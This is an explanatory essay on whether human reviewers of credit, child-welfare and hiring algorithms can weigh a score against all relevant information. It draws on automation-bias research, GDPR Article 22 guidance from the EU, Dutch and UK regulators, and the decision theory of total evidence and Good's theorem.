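# Whether human reviewers can weigh an algorithm's recommendation against all relevant information

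## Scores, recommendations and the people who review them

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a person considers an algorithm's output before it affects anyone. Banks, criminal courts and child welfare agencies use statistical models that give each case a number, and often an official sees that number before deciding. Data protection regulators in Europe expect this official to consider everything relevant to the case, with the number as one item among the rest, rather than just sign off. It is not obvious that people can do this, because someone may read a whole file and still give the number too much or too little weight without noticing.

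A *score* is the number an algorithm gives a case, usually the estimated chance of some event. That event, such as a borrower's default or a defendant's rearrest, is the *predicted outcome*. The *inputs* are the data the algorithm uses to compute the score. A *recommendation* is an action the algorithm proposes, often by comparing the score with a cut-off. The *reviewer* is the person who sees the score or the recommendation and can change the decision.

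### From past records to a score

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises US banks, explains to its examiners how credit scoring models are built in a manual chapter, *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), whose text dates from March 2007. According to the chapter, a modeller begins with a sample of past accounts and sorts them into good and bad. For ordinary borrowers, a bad account is typically one where payments ran 90 days late or the bank wrote off the debt. The sample normally includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 applicants whom the bank turned away. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have paid, so the modeller has to infer it.

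The modeller then looks for facts that separated the good accounts from the bad. There may be hundreds of candidates, and only a few survive: past payment record, current debts, time at the present address, time with the current employer. Each possible answer earns a number of points, and the applicant's points add up:

total = points for payment record + points for debts + points for time in job + …

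By itself, a total of 180 points only ranks an applicant above or below others. To turn it into a probability, the bank has to check what share of borrowers with that total had accounts that went bad, which is called calibration. The conversion differs between lenders. In the FDIC's example, a credit bureau's chart shows one bad account in 20 at a certain score, while a bank finds five in 20 among its own customers.

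The US Federal Reserve did the same exercise on a large scale for its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Its researchers obtained the credit records of 301,536 people as of June 30, 2003, and again as of December 31, 2004, and used the later records to measure who had run into payment trouble over those 18 months. The credit bureau supplied 312 ready-made summary variables, all of them about credit, such as the age of a person's oldest account. A score that a lender buys from a bureau may therefore contain nothing about the applicant's pay, whereas an *application score*, which draws on the lender's own form, can include income and length of employment. A reviewer who does not know which kind of score they are looking at cannot tell whether it already reflects the applicant's salary.

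### A loan applicant with a new contract

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a loan at a bank that uses an algorithm to score applications. Based partly on her income of $24,000 last year, the algorithm estimates a 20% chance that she will default within two years. The bank refuses applicants above 15%, so the recommendation is to refuse. She then hands the loan officer a signed contract for a new job that starts next month and pays $36,000.

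The calculation is correct. If the bank has calibrated the score properly, about one in five borrowers with her inputs defaults. But the contract is also relevant to whether she will repay, and it was not among the algorithm's inputs. Relevant information that is missing from the inputs is called *contextual information*. Last year's payslip is relevant but not contextual, because the score already reflects it. If the officer grants the loan, that is an *override*, a decision that departs from the recommendation.

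The 20% score is a prediction, but a bank chooses the 15% cut-off by comparing the revenue from approving more people with the losses that come with them. Two banks could therefore agree on this applicant's chance of default and make opposite recommendations. The FDIC notes that some lenders set a band of scores instead of a single cut-off and have a person look more closely at everyone inside the band.

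A recommendation can also be harder to reject than to accept. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave to its child welfare hotline workers. For each child named in a call, one model estimated the chance that the authorities would later remove the child from home, and another estimated the chance of a further call about the child. The tool converted these probabilities to scores from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score for any child in the call. A removal score of 18 or more produced the label "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate. The worker could override the label, but only with a supervisor's approval. A worker who follows such a label may believe the score, or may just not want to ask the supervisor.

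### What the number leaves out

The score leaves out the contract because the contract is too recent. Scorecards generally have this weakness because they take time to build and rest on long histories. The FDIC remarks that they could be called antiquated on the day they enter service. A model built in years of growth may do badly in a recession. Inputs can also be false, as when a credit report contains an error, and the effect on the score depends on how much weight the formula gives the false item.

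Other facts, such as what a caller has just told a hotline worker about a child, never become inputs because no database holds them in a usable form.

A score also predicts only one outcome, while the decision usually has several aims, and more data would not fix this. Credit scores are good at estimating the chance of default but generally poor at estimating how much money the bank would lose. In child welfare, De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the decision to investigate depends on the agency's resources, any recent investigation and the content of the call, as well as the risk to the child. A worker who trusts the score completely may therefore still have good reason to decide the other way.

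Reviewers can have legitimate reasons to override a score. The FDIC describes an override as a way to bring in information that the scoring system does not consider. It also tells examiners to expect banks to use overrides with considerable caution when the system is predicting losses well, since constant overrides defeat the purpose of a cut-off. Data protection guidance, by contrast, treats a reviewer who almost never disagrees as a warning sign. In Europe, a risk department could plausibly tell a loan officer that overrides are too frequent while the privacy lawyers say they are too rare. Judging either complaint requires knowing which cases were overridden as well as how many.

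### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for following an automated aid, or failing to act without its prompt, despite available evidence that the aid is wrong. An error of commission is doing what the aid wrongly proposes, as when the officer refuses the applicant despite the contract on the desk. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid raised no alarm. For example, the officer might approve a loan for another applicant with an excellent score without considering a report in that morning's paper that his employer has closed.

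In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in a simplified flight simulator. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, although the experimenter had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

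Blind faith does not explain this well, because the students thought the aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Across all 100 events, the students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 and the others to about 84. The aid improved performance overall but worsened it on the few events where it failed, and those few are the reason for having a reviewer. These numbers can't be carried over to a bank, because the students were undergraduates who also had a joystick to attend to, and a loan officer has more time and more to lose. But a research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

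*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency: people reject an algorithm in favour of a less accurate human judgement, especially after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how well real business school students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model and the true results, some saw only their own forecasts and the results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Each then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster.

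The participants in that study had the same data about each student as the model had, so preferring their own forecasts only made their predictions less accurate. An officer who departs from a score because of information the algorithm lacked is in a different position, and calling that aversion would assume, rather than show, that the officer was wrong to do so.

De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias mostly use diagnostic tasks, where a true answer exists at the time and a person could in principle find it, as Skitka's students could by looking at the gauge. Studies of aversion mostly use forecasts of what people will do. Loan decisions also depend on a forecast. A reviewer can't check whether a borrower will default, and if the applicant does repay, that does not prove that 20% was the wrong estimate. In forecasting, "evidence that the aid is wrong" has to mean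 evidence that would change a well-informed estimate, which is harder for a reviewer to recognise and for a researcher to score.

### Where the requirement comes from

Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected rules that governments and public bodies have written for human reviewers. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about contested risk assessment tools in the United States. Twenty of them restrict *solely automated* decisions, which in data protection law are decisions without meaningful human involvement. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven go further by calling for "meaningful" human input. Green found the documents through searches, academic literature and news reports, and chose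 the American tools because they were controversial, so these proportions may not hold for laws worldwide.

None of the seven defines "meaningful" with any precision. Green drew three components from them:

- The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, which takes both competence and authority.
- The reviewer must understand how the algorithm works and reaches its results.
- The reviewer must not depend on the algorithm, and must thoroughly consider all the information relevant to the decision.

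The last of these contains two demands, and a reviewer can meet one without meeting the other. A loan officer who never looks at the score does not depend on it, but has not considered all the relevant information, because the score is part of that information.

Green's list describes what a reviewer should do but leaves open whether doing it helps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a more recent framework, measures oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In this framework, success depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. An officer who read every page and weighed it all in good faith would still fail by that standard if the resulting loans were worse than those the score alone would have produced.

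Green judged the demand that reviewers consider all relevant information "difficult (if not impossible)" to meet in practice. He relied mainly on the finding that automation bias survives training and explicit instructions to verify, and on experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions, which suggest that people who see a risk score give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

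These grounds concern different things. A reviewer may never look at the other information, may look at it but not use it, may combine it wrongly with the score, or may weigh the aims of the decision differently because the score makes one of them more prominent. Research on automation bias covers the first two possibilities, often without separating them. Skitka's definition of a commission error, for example, includes both the person who never checked the gauge and the person who checked it and followed the aid anyway. The bail and sentencing experiments concern the last possibility. Neither body of research establishes how the loan officer uses the contract after reading it, or whether the bank would be better off if the officer had not read it. Green's judgement has to be tested against the rest of the evidence on each of these points separately, because a reviewer who never opens the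 file needs a different remedy from one who reads it but combines it wrongly with the score.

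## What regulators require a reviewer to consider

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions in which no person has taken a meaningful part. European law does not directly require a loan officer to consider everything relevant to an application, and it leaves regulators to explain what counts as meaningful. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, lists three conditions that must all be met for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or effects of similar weight. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

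A bank may take such automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. Article 22 does not apply if a loan officer is meaningfully involved in the decision before a loan is refused. The officer must therefore consider the relevant information for the bank to claim that a person took the decision. Otherwise, the decision counts as solely automated, even if it was sound.

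### From "available" data to "relevant" data

In its draft *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, adopted on 3 October 2017, the Article 29 Working Party gave an early account of what a reviewer has to do. The Working Party, a group of the EU's national data protection authorities, warned organisations that they could not escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles and never influences the result, the decision is still solely automated. A genuine reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider "all the available input and output data".

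The Working Party revised the guidelines on 6 February 2018, changing that last phrase so that reviewers should now consider "all the relevant data". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, endorsed the revised guidelines that May, and they are still the usual reference for Article 22.

An officer could have complied with the 2017 sentence without reading the loan applicant's signed contract for her new job, because the contract is neither an input nor an output of the algorithm. The 2018 sentence requires the officer to consider it, because it bears on whether the applicant will repay. The officer also no longer has to consider inputs that are irrelevant to the case. But someone now has to judge which data are relevant, and the Working Party gave no test for that.

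The two versions are more alike than these sentences suggest, because both contain an example in which an automated process produces a recommendation and a person "reviews and takes account of other factors" before deciding. The Working Party says that decision is not solely automated. So the draft already described a reviewer who considers more than the recommendation, but only in an example.

Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, objected to the draft before the revision. In its *Comments to the Article 29 Working Party Guidelines* (2017), the group argued that considering all available input and output data is not always feasible with big data and machine learning, and would not be enough to show meaningful involvement anyway. It cited automation bias, and criminal courts where a judge formally decides but a risk score can determine the outcome.

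The revised wording partly addresses the first objection. No loan officer could weigh hundreds of credit variables one by one, and an officer who is allowed to ignore the irrelevant ones has a more manageable job. But the set of relevant facts, unlike a list of inputs, has no fixed limit. The revision does not address the second objection, since an officer can read everything relevant and still just follow the score.

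Privacy International proposed a stricter test. The reviewer should be able to determine whether the profile is accurate, fair and free of discrimination, which requires technical understanding and a system that people can interpret and audit. A reviewer who sees cases one at a time can't check all of this. A loan officer can notice that a credit report lists a debt the applicant has already paid, but would need the records of many borrowers to learn whether one in five borrowers with her inputs really defaults. The group also asked whether a model that nobody can interpret always produces solely automated decisions, because nobody can be meaningfully involved in them. The revised passage on human involvement does not answer this question.

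### Review before a decision and review after a complaint

The guidelines also cover cases where an organisation lawfully takes solely automated decisions and someone asks for human intervention. Here the Working Party called for "a thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including any additional information the complainant provides. It kept this sentence from its 2017 draft in the 2018 version. In the draft, a person handling a complaint had a wider duty than a person reviewing a recommendation before the decision. The revision brought the two duties closer together, although a duty to "consider" data is still weaker than a duty of "thorough assessment", and only the complaint rule mentions information the complainant adds.

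The two duties also differ in how a reviewer learns the relevant facts. After a refusal, the applicant can send in her contract and explain why the score is out of date, so the reviewer has the missing fact and knows that it is in dispute. An officer who reviews the recommendation beforehand may have only the file, which may not suggest that the applicant has changed jobs. The 2018 sentence does not specify whether the officer must ask. But review after a complaint protects only those who complain, and a borrower whom the bank approves by mistake has no reason to complain.

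The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took up both duties in 2019. That April, *Automated Decision Making*, by Binns and Gallo, summarised what the ICO and the EDPB had already published about review before a decision. Reviewers must "weigh-up" and "interpret" the recommendation, consider all available input data, and take additional factors into account. The phrase about available input data resembles the Working Party's abandoned draft, which had been revised more than a year earlier. The requirement to consider additional factors makes up for that narrower wording, since the contract is plainly one of them.

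"Weigh up" is also more demanding than "consider". It implies that the recommendation and the other facts should each influence the decision, but the summary gives no method for deciding how much. Suppose one officer concludes that the new salary lowers the applicant's chance of default from 20% to 17%, and another concludes that it lowers it to 10%. With a cut-off of 15%, the first refuses and the second approves. Both have weighed up the recommendation, and a regulator watching them could not fault either for leaving something out.

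Binns and Gallo thought that in complex systems, automation bias and a lack of interpretability could also turn a nominally human decision into a solely automated one. On this view, a bank could give its officers complete files and full authority to override the score, and still fall under Article 22 because in practice they defer to it.

That August, in *Fully automated decision making AI systems*, Binns and Gallo wrote that they expected many challenges to automated decisions to be valid, for two reasons. The person's circumstances may differ substantially from those in the data behind the model. Or the designers may have made a questionable choice, such as grouping everyone aged 20 to 39 together when finer age bands would have produced different predictions. An applicant can tell the reviewer about her unusual circumstances, but she is unlikely to know how the modeller grouped ages, and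 the reviewer may not know either. Even a thorough assessment of her file would probably miss a design error like this. Binns and Gallo therefore also wanted organisations to track which decisions change after a challenge, and to amend the system if this happens regularly.

### When the score has already decided the case

The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the reach of Article 22 on 7 December 2023, when it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. According to Rijo, a score that one company produces can now itself be an automated decision if the bank that uses it "draws strongly" on it. A paper from the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), explains that Article 22 applies even when a human takes the final decision on an application, if that decision depends mainly on the automatically generated probability.

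The Working Party had asked what the reviewer considers, whereas the Court's test concerns how far the outcome depends on the score. The two tests can give different results. An officer might read 200 files with care, find nothing in 190 of them that would change a well-informed estimate, and follow the score in those 190. This officer has considered all the relevant data, yet the outcomes depend mainly on the score. An officer who overrode one in four recommendations at random would make the outcomes depend less on the score while considering none of the data. The phrase "draws strongly" does not by itself settle how a court should treat the careful officer. If a court counted only how often decisions match the score, a bank with an accurate score would have the most trouble showing that its staff do any work.

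The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had to apply the ruling to government agencies that use algorithms to select cases for inspection. Its advice (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) accepted that agencies may use automated risk selection without a specific law, so that people can then assess the selected cases with meaningful human intervention. The agency must first have examined and countered the risk of discrimination. On this approach, a score may determine whose file an official opens, but the official's own assessment must determine what happens next. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), the national tax administration received a letter from the authority in August 2025 asking for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22, among other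 rules.

Under Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, human oversight of high-risk AI systems must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people who oversee a system must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because a reviewer could know this and still do so.

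### The Dutch guidance on relevant factors

The same Dutch authority gives the fullest official account of what a reviewer should consider. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), a consultation draft published in March 2025, has a section headed "All relevant factors" that sets out what the 2018 wording implies. According to the draft, the relevant data can include more than the algorithm processed, such as information that the person adds. Reviewers should be able to decide whether to use the algorithm's data, other data or both; otherwise, the decision may still count as solely automated. An organisation can list factors in advance, but reviewers should be free to add others.

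The authority's examples are mostly small things that a person would spot quickly:

- A misplaced comma produces an enormous amount, which the algorithm flags as a sign of fraud.
- An address field is empty because the person's address is protected, and the algorithm draws a wrong conclusion from the gap.
- A warehouse worker clocks in later than colleagues and the algorithm flags underperformance, although the worker had a dentist's appointment that day.

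In the first example the reviewer reinterprets an input, and in the other two the reviewer relies on a fact the algorithm never had. All three are easy because the algorithm's conclusion no longer holds once the reviewer sees the typing error or the appointment. The new employment contract is harder to weigh because it makes default less likely without making the 20% score a mistake, and the officer has to decide how much less likely. The authority gives reviewers more help in noticing relevant facts than in combining those facts with a score.

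The draft also acknowledges that people may have biases an algorithm lacks and may struggle to consider all relevant factors at once. Too much data can overwhelm reviewers, and too little leaves them unable to decide well. The draft also covers anchoring, in which a number or label seen beforehand pulls a person's judgement towards it. For example, a reviewer who first sees the words "potential fraudster" will judge what follows differently. In another example, an interviewer doubts that a candidate has leadership qualities, then sees that an algorithm gave the candidate a 9 for leadership based on the cover letter. The interviewer may begin to distrust their own impression, which is harder to justify than a number.

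The authority also does not want reviewers to gather everything they can. The GDPR obliges organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, and it restricts sensitive kinds of data further. Requests for more information can also burden the person. These limits considerably narrow what "all relevant information" can mean. A loan officer who asks every applicant about pregnancy, illness and marriage plans might learn facts somewhat relevant to repayment, but would probably break data protection law by asking.

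The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises responses from government bodies, companies, trade associations and academics. Some made much the same point as Privacy International had eight years earlier, that meaningful intervention is impossible when nobody can explain the algorithm or its data in terms people understand. Others wanted the guidance to address people's tendency to concentrate on the information in front of them and ignore what is missing. This tendency makes it harder for reviewers to fulfil a duty to consider contextual information, which may not appear on their screens. Respondents also warned against shifting responsibility to individual reviewers when errors often result from the organisation's broader choices.

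The authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the guidance kept the requirement that reviewers consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, and that it recommends monitoring override rates, among other measures. The accompanying announcement, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presented the guidance as practical help for organisations. The consultation draft had already said that it was not a checklist, and several respondents had asked about its legal status.

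### The British change of 2025 and the ICO's new draft

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now take significant decisions solely by automated means if they provide safeguards, except where the decision involves especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change: "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

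A British bank therefore has less reason than a Dutch one to have an officer review the algorithm's score before a refusal. It can let the algorithm refuse and have someone review the cases that people contest. This makes the duty to review after a complaint more important relative to the duty to review before a decision. A reviewer handling complaints is more likely to receive the missing fact but sees far fewer cases.

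The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", but gives little guidance on what makes involvement meaningful. The version for law enforcement bodies appears under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) in the amended Data Protection Act. It adds that anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as a credit score. The definition does not mention the data that a reviewer should look at.

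The ICO filled the gap with draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, lists five criteria. The reviewer should assess the decision when doing so can affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, and have suitable training. The reviewer should also take into account "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based".

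Taken literally, this is narrower than all relevant information. Under the first criterion, the reviewer is to "assess and review the decision", so "the decision" seems to be something that already exists, namely the algorithm's proposal. The data on which it was based are then the algorithm's inputs, which did not include the applicant's contract. On this reading, the ICO has returned roughly to the Working Party's 2017 draft. "The decision" could instead mean the officer's final decision, in which case the contract counts if the officer used it. But an officer who ignored the contract would also have considered everything on which the decision was based, so nobody could fail the criterion.

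The ICO's examples of meaningful involvement include both narrow and broad reviews. In one, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager issues a warning "following a review of that data". The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement, although the manager apparently looked only at the system's own records. Those records would not have included the Dutch warehouse worker's dental appointment. The ICO also accepts an example from its report on recruitment, in which a recruiter goes through every candidate's score and answers and has access to additional factors such as CVs.

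The ICO also calls its five criteria "non-exhaustive", and a reviewer with real discretion is free to use the contract. The draft therefore permits the officer to consider contextual information but does not clearly require it. If the officer ignored the contract, the bank would have a plausible defence under the fifth criterion, but a much weaker one under the 2018 guidelines or the Dutch guidance.

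The British draft is strict in other respects. Reviewers must apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision, and helping to design the system does not count as involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

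The wording may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Freeths (*ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*). Another law firm, Edwin Coe, expected final guidance later in the year, before a statutory code of practice (*AI and recruitment*). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO was also still gathering material for the code through a call for evidence about AI agents (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

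### What the ICO found in recruitment

On the day it issued the draft, the ICO reported on how employers use automated tools to select job applicants. It had engaged with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The tools typically analyse written answers or skills tests and score each candidate's suitability. Most employers believed the tools only supported human decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. In its chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO concluded that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

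The ICO's case study describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green and also gives the manager their full answers. The manager has been trained to review every candidate but has many applications to get through, so concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of red candidates to be solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them.

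A manager who uses the scores to choose which applicants' answers to read can therefore meaningfully review some candidates but not others. The manager will probably notice a weak candidate with a green score, because they read that candidate's answers. But nobody reads the answers of a strong candidate with a red score, so the mistake goes unnoticed even though the answers would prove the score wrong.

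The employers were not a random sample, and the ICO reports evidence "suggesting" that managers were unlikely to open low-scoring applications, but not how often they opened them. The evidence also concerns only the first of the possible failures, failing to look. It does not show how well managers combined the score with candidates' answers when they did read them.

The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said that they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. Another survey found that 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data used automated decision-making in 2024, although the figure was 10% among large firms. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as decision support, and infers that solely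 automated decisions are rare because people remain involved. Its own recruitment findings undercut this inference and cast doubt on what organisations say about themselves, because most of the employers in those findings also called their tools decision support, and the ICO concluded that they were wrong.

The same uncertainty applies to lending. According to Bank of England figures from 2024, cited in the impact assessment, 55% of AI applications in UK financial firms involve automated decision-making but only 2% of such uses are fully autonomous. For nearly all the rest, the legal position depends on what the human contributes, which cannot be determined from the system's label.

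The ICO says employers must either provide the safeguards for automated decisions or ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate. In the EU, the EDPB has chosen automated decision-making in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027, as Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reported in December 2026.

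## What counts as relevant, and how a score should be combined with it

A loan officer who wants to follow the European guidelines has to work out which facts are relevant and how each should affect the decision. Relevant facts can matter in different ways, and an officer who treats them all as more evidence about default will get some cases wrong.

### Four kinds of relevant information

The score already reflects the inputs, so reading last year's payslip again should normally leave the officer's estimate where it was.

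Contextual information about the predicted outcome should change the estimate. After reading the new contract, the officer should put the applicant's chance of default below 20%.

Other considerations matter to the decision without changing how likely the predicted outcome is. A judge deciding on bail has to consider the defendant's liberty as well as the chance of rearrest, and a judge passing sentence has to consider what the offender deserves. A lender might care about the hardship a refusal would cause. These considerations affect how much risk the decision-maker should accept. The bank's 15% cut-off makes sense if a default costs it about 5.7 times what it earns on a repaid loan, because at 15% the expected gains and losses cancel out (0.85 × 1 ≈ 0.15 × 5.7). If the bank also considered the applicant's hardship, it would accept a chance of default somewhat above 15%, but her score would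 still be 20%.

The officer may also find a reason to doubt the score itself. The credit report may list a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name, or the bank may have built the model before a recession. The mistaken debt isn't evidence about the applicant's finances, but it makes 20% the wrong number for her. The bank should correct the input and run the model again, since an officer cannot see how much the debt affected her score. A recession is harder to deal with because the bank doesn't yet have repayment records from a downturn that has just begun.

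One fact can be relevant in more than one way. A defendant who is the only carer of a small child may be less likely to flee, and detaining them would also do more harm. A judge may consider the child for both reasons, because the first concerns the chance of flight and the second concerns how much risk is worth accepting.

### The principle of total evidence

Long before the GDPR, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1947) put forward a general form of the regulators' demand in *On the application of inductive logic*. Under his principle of total evidence, anyone who assigns a probability should use all the evidence available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he regarded this as a rule for applying the logic of probability, not part of the logic itself. The logic alone can't determine which evidence to use, because two different probabilities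 can both be correct, each relative to its own evidence.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts an example that the Polish logician published in 1931. A card drawn from a pack and laid face down has a 3/13 chance of being a court card (a jack, queen or king). An onlooker then notices a mark on its back, and knows that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. Both 3/13 and 1/5 are correct, but anyone betting on the card would rather use 1/5. Similarly, 20% is the right chance of default for somebody with the applicant's inputs, and a lower figure is right for somebody who also has a new contract.

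Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, limits the principle to relevant evidence, which excludes only evidence that leaves the probability unchanged. This gives the officer the test that the Working Party did not provide. A fact is relevant to default if it would change the chance of default, given everything else the officer knows. Last year's payslip is therefore relevant to an officer with no score, but normally irrelevant to one who has the score. Facts about hardship and desert need a broader test, which is whether they could change which decision is best.

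In *The principle of total evidence reprised*, Taroni, Aitken and colleagues (2024) describe a murder trial in Venice in which they think the court broke this principle. The victim had been wearing a gold necklace, and investigators found a broken necklace in a suspect's flat. One laboratory tested it for human cells and got a negative result. A second laboratory later found the victim's DNA on it, although nobody could rule out contamination. A fingermark in the victim's blood matched neither the victim nor the suspect. The shoe marks at the scene did not match the suspect's shoes, and the first laboratory had found none of the victim's blood on the suspect's belongings. According to Taroni and colleagues, the court considered only the second laboratory's DNA result. It imposed a life sentence, which two higher courts upheld. All the other findings were already available and would have taken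 almost no effort to consider. A reviewer who follows a score and ignores a full file makes a similar mistake, even when the decision turns out to be right.

### Good's proof

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Torsell explains that Frank Ramsey, Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had each reached a similar result earlier.

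Schurz illustrates the proof with an umbrella. The chance of rain tomorrow is 20%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and going without is worth 0 either way. The expected value of carrying it is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so without more evidence it is best to leave it at home. If a barometer has fallen, the chance of rain is 95% and carrying the umbrella is worth 2.8 on average. If it has not fallen, the chance is 15% and carrying the umbrella is worth −0.4. Someone who checks the barometer takes the umbrella only when it has fallen, and so does better on average on those days than someone who always leaves it at home, and no worse on the others. For these figures to be consistent, the barometer must fall on one day in 16, which makes checking it worth 2.8 ÷ 16, or about 0.18 a day.

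The general argument has two steps. Suppose first that a person looks at the evidence but takes the same action whatever it turns out to be. Looking then makes no difference, because the action's value averaged over the possible findings equals its value beforehand. But a person who looks is also free to choose a different action for some findings, and will do so only where that action is better. Hence:

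average, over the findings, of the value of the best action for each ≥ value of the best single action for all the findings

The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the person finds.

The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why people should use the evidence they already have, whereas Good's proof is about collecting more evidence. Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation, so the proof applies as long as consulting them takes practically no time or money. For a loan officer, the proof covers both opening an envelope on the desk and phoning the new employer, but the phone call takes time.

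Several assumptions limit how far a regulator can rely on the proof. The evidence must be free, or nearly so, and learning it must not itself change the value of the options. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz 2021) describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would sensibly refuse to hear who the villain is because knowing would spoil the novel. Similarly, an official who reads someone's medical file may do harm just by reading it, whatever the decision.

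Looking for information must also not change what there is to find. In some of Schwarz's other cases, somebody has predicted the chooser's decision and set the payoffs accordingly. Schurz replies that decision theory cannot sensibly advise someone if past events have already fixed their choice. Banks face a more ordinary version of the problem. If applicants learn that officers approve anyone with a new contract, some will get a friend to write one, and contracts will become weaker evidence.

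Good's most important assumption here is that people revise their probabilities correctly when they learn something and then choose the action with the highest expected value. A reviewer who reads the contract and misjudges it may do worse than one who never read it. The proof therefore supports giving an ideal reviewer all the information, but we need evidence about how human reviewers perform to know whether it applies to them.

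### When a score makes its inputs redundant

Schurz discusses an employer who needs a strong worker for a factory. Men are stronger on average, so an applicant's sex helps predict performance if the employer knows nothing else. Once the employer has tested each applicant's strength and the other qualities that directly affect the work, sex adds nothing to the prediction. Statisticians say the test results *screen off* sex.

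A score can screen off its inputs in the same way. If it equals the true chance of default among people with exactly the applicant's inputs, an officer who knows the score learns nothing more about default from the payslip. Calibration alone does not guarantee this. Suppose 200 borrowers have a score of 20% and 40 of them default, so the score is calibrated for this group. Of the 100 who have been in their jobs for years, 10 default, compared with 30 of the 100 who are new in their jobs. Time in the job is still informative because the formula gave it too few points.

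*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) shows how to tell the two situations apart. The researchers studied 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, for whom hospitals can compute a risk score from nine inputs. At most levels of the score, patients whom physicians admitted were more likely to come to harm than patients with the same score whom they sent home. The physicians may have known things that the inputs left out, or they may have made better use of the inputs than the formula did. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared patients whose nine inputs were identical. Physicians' decisions about these patients still appeared to reflect information from outside the nine inputs. But the patients formed 669 groups, most with only a few members, so this evidence was only suggestive.

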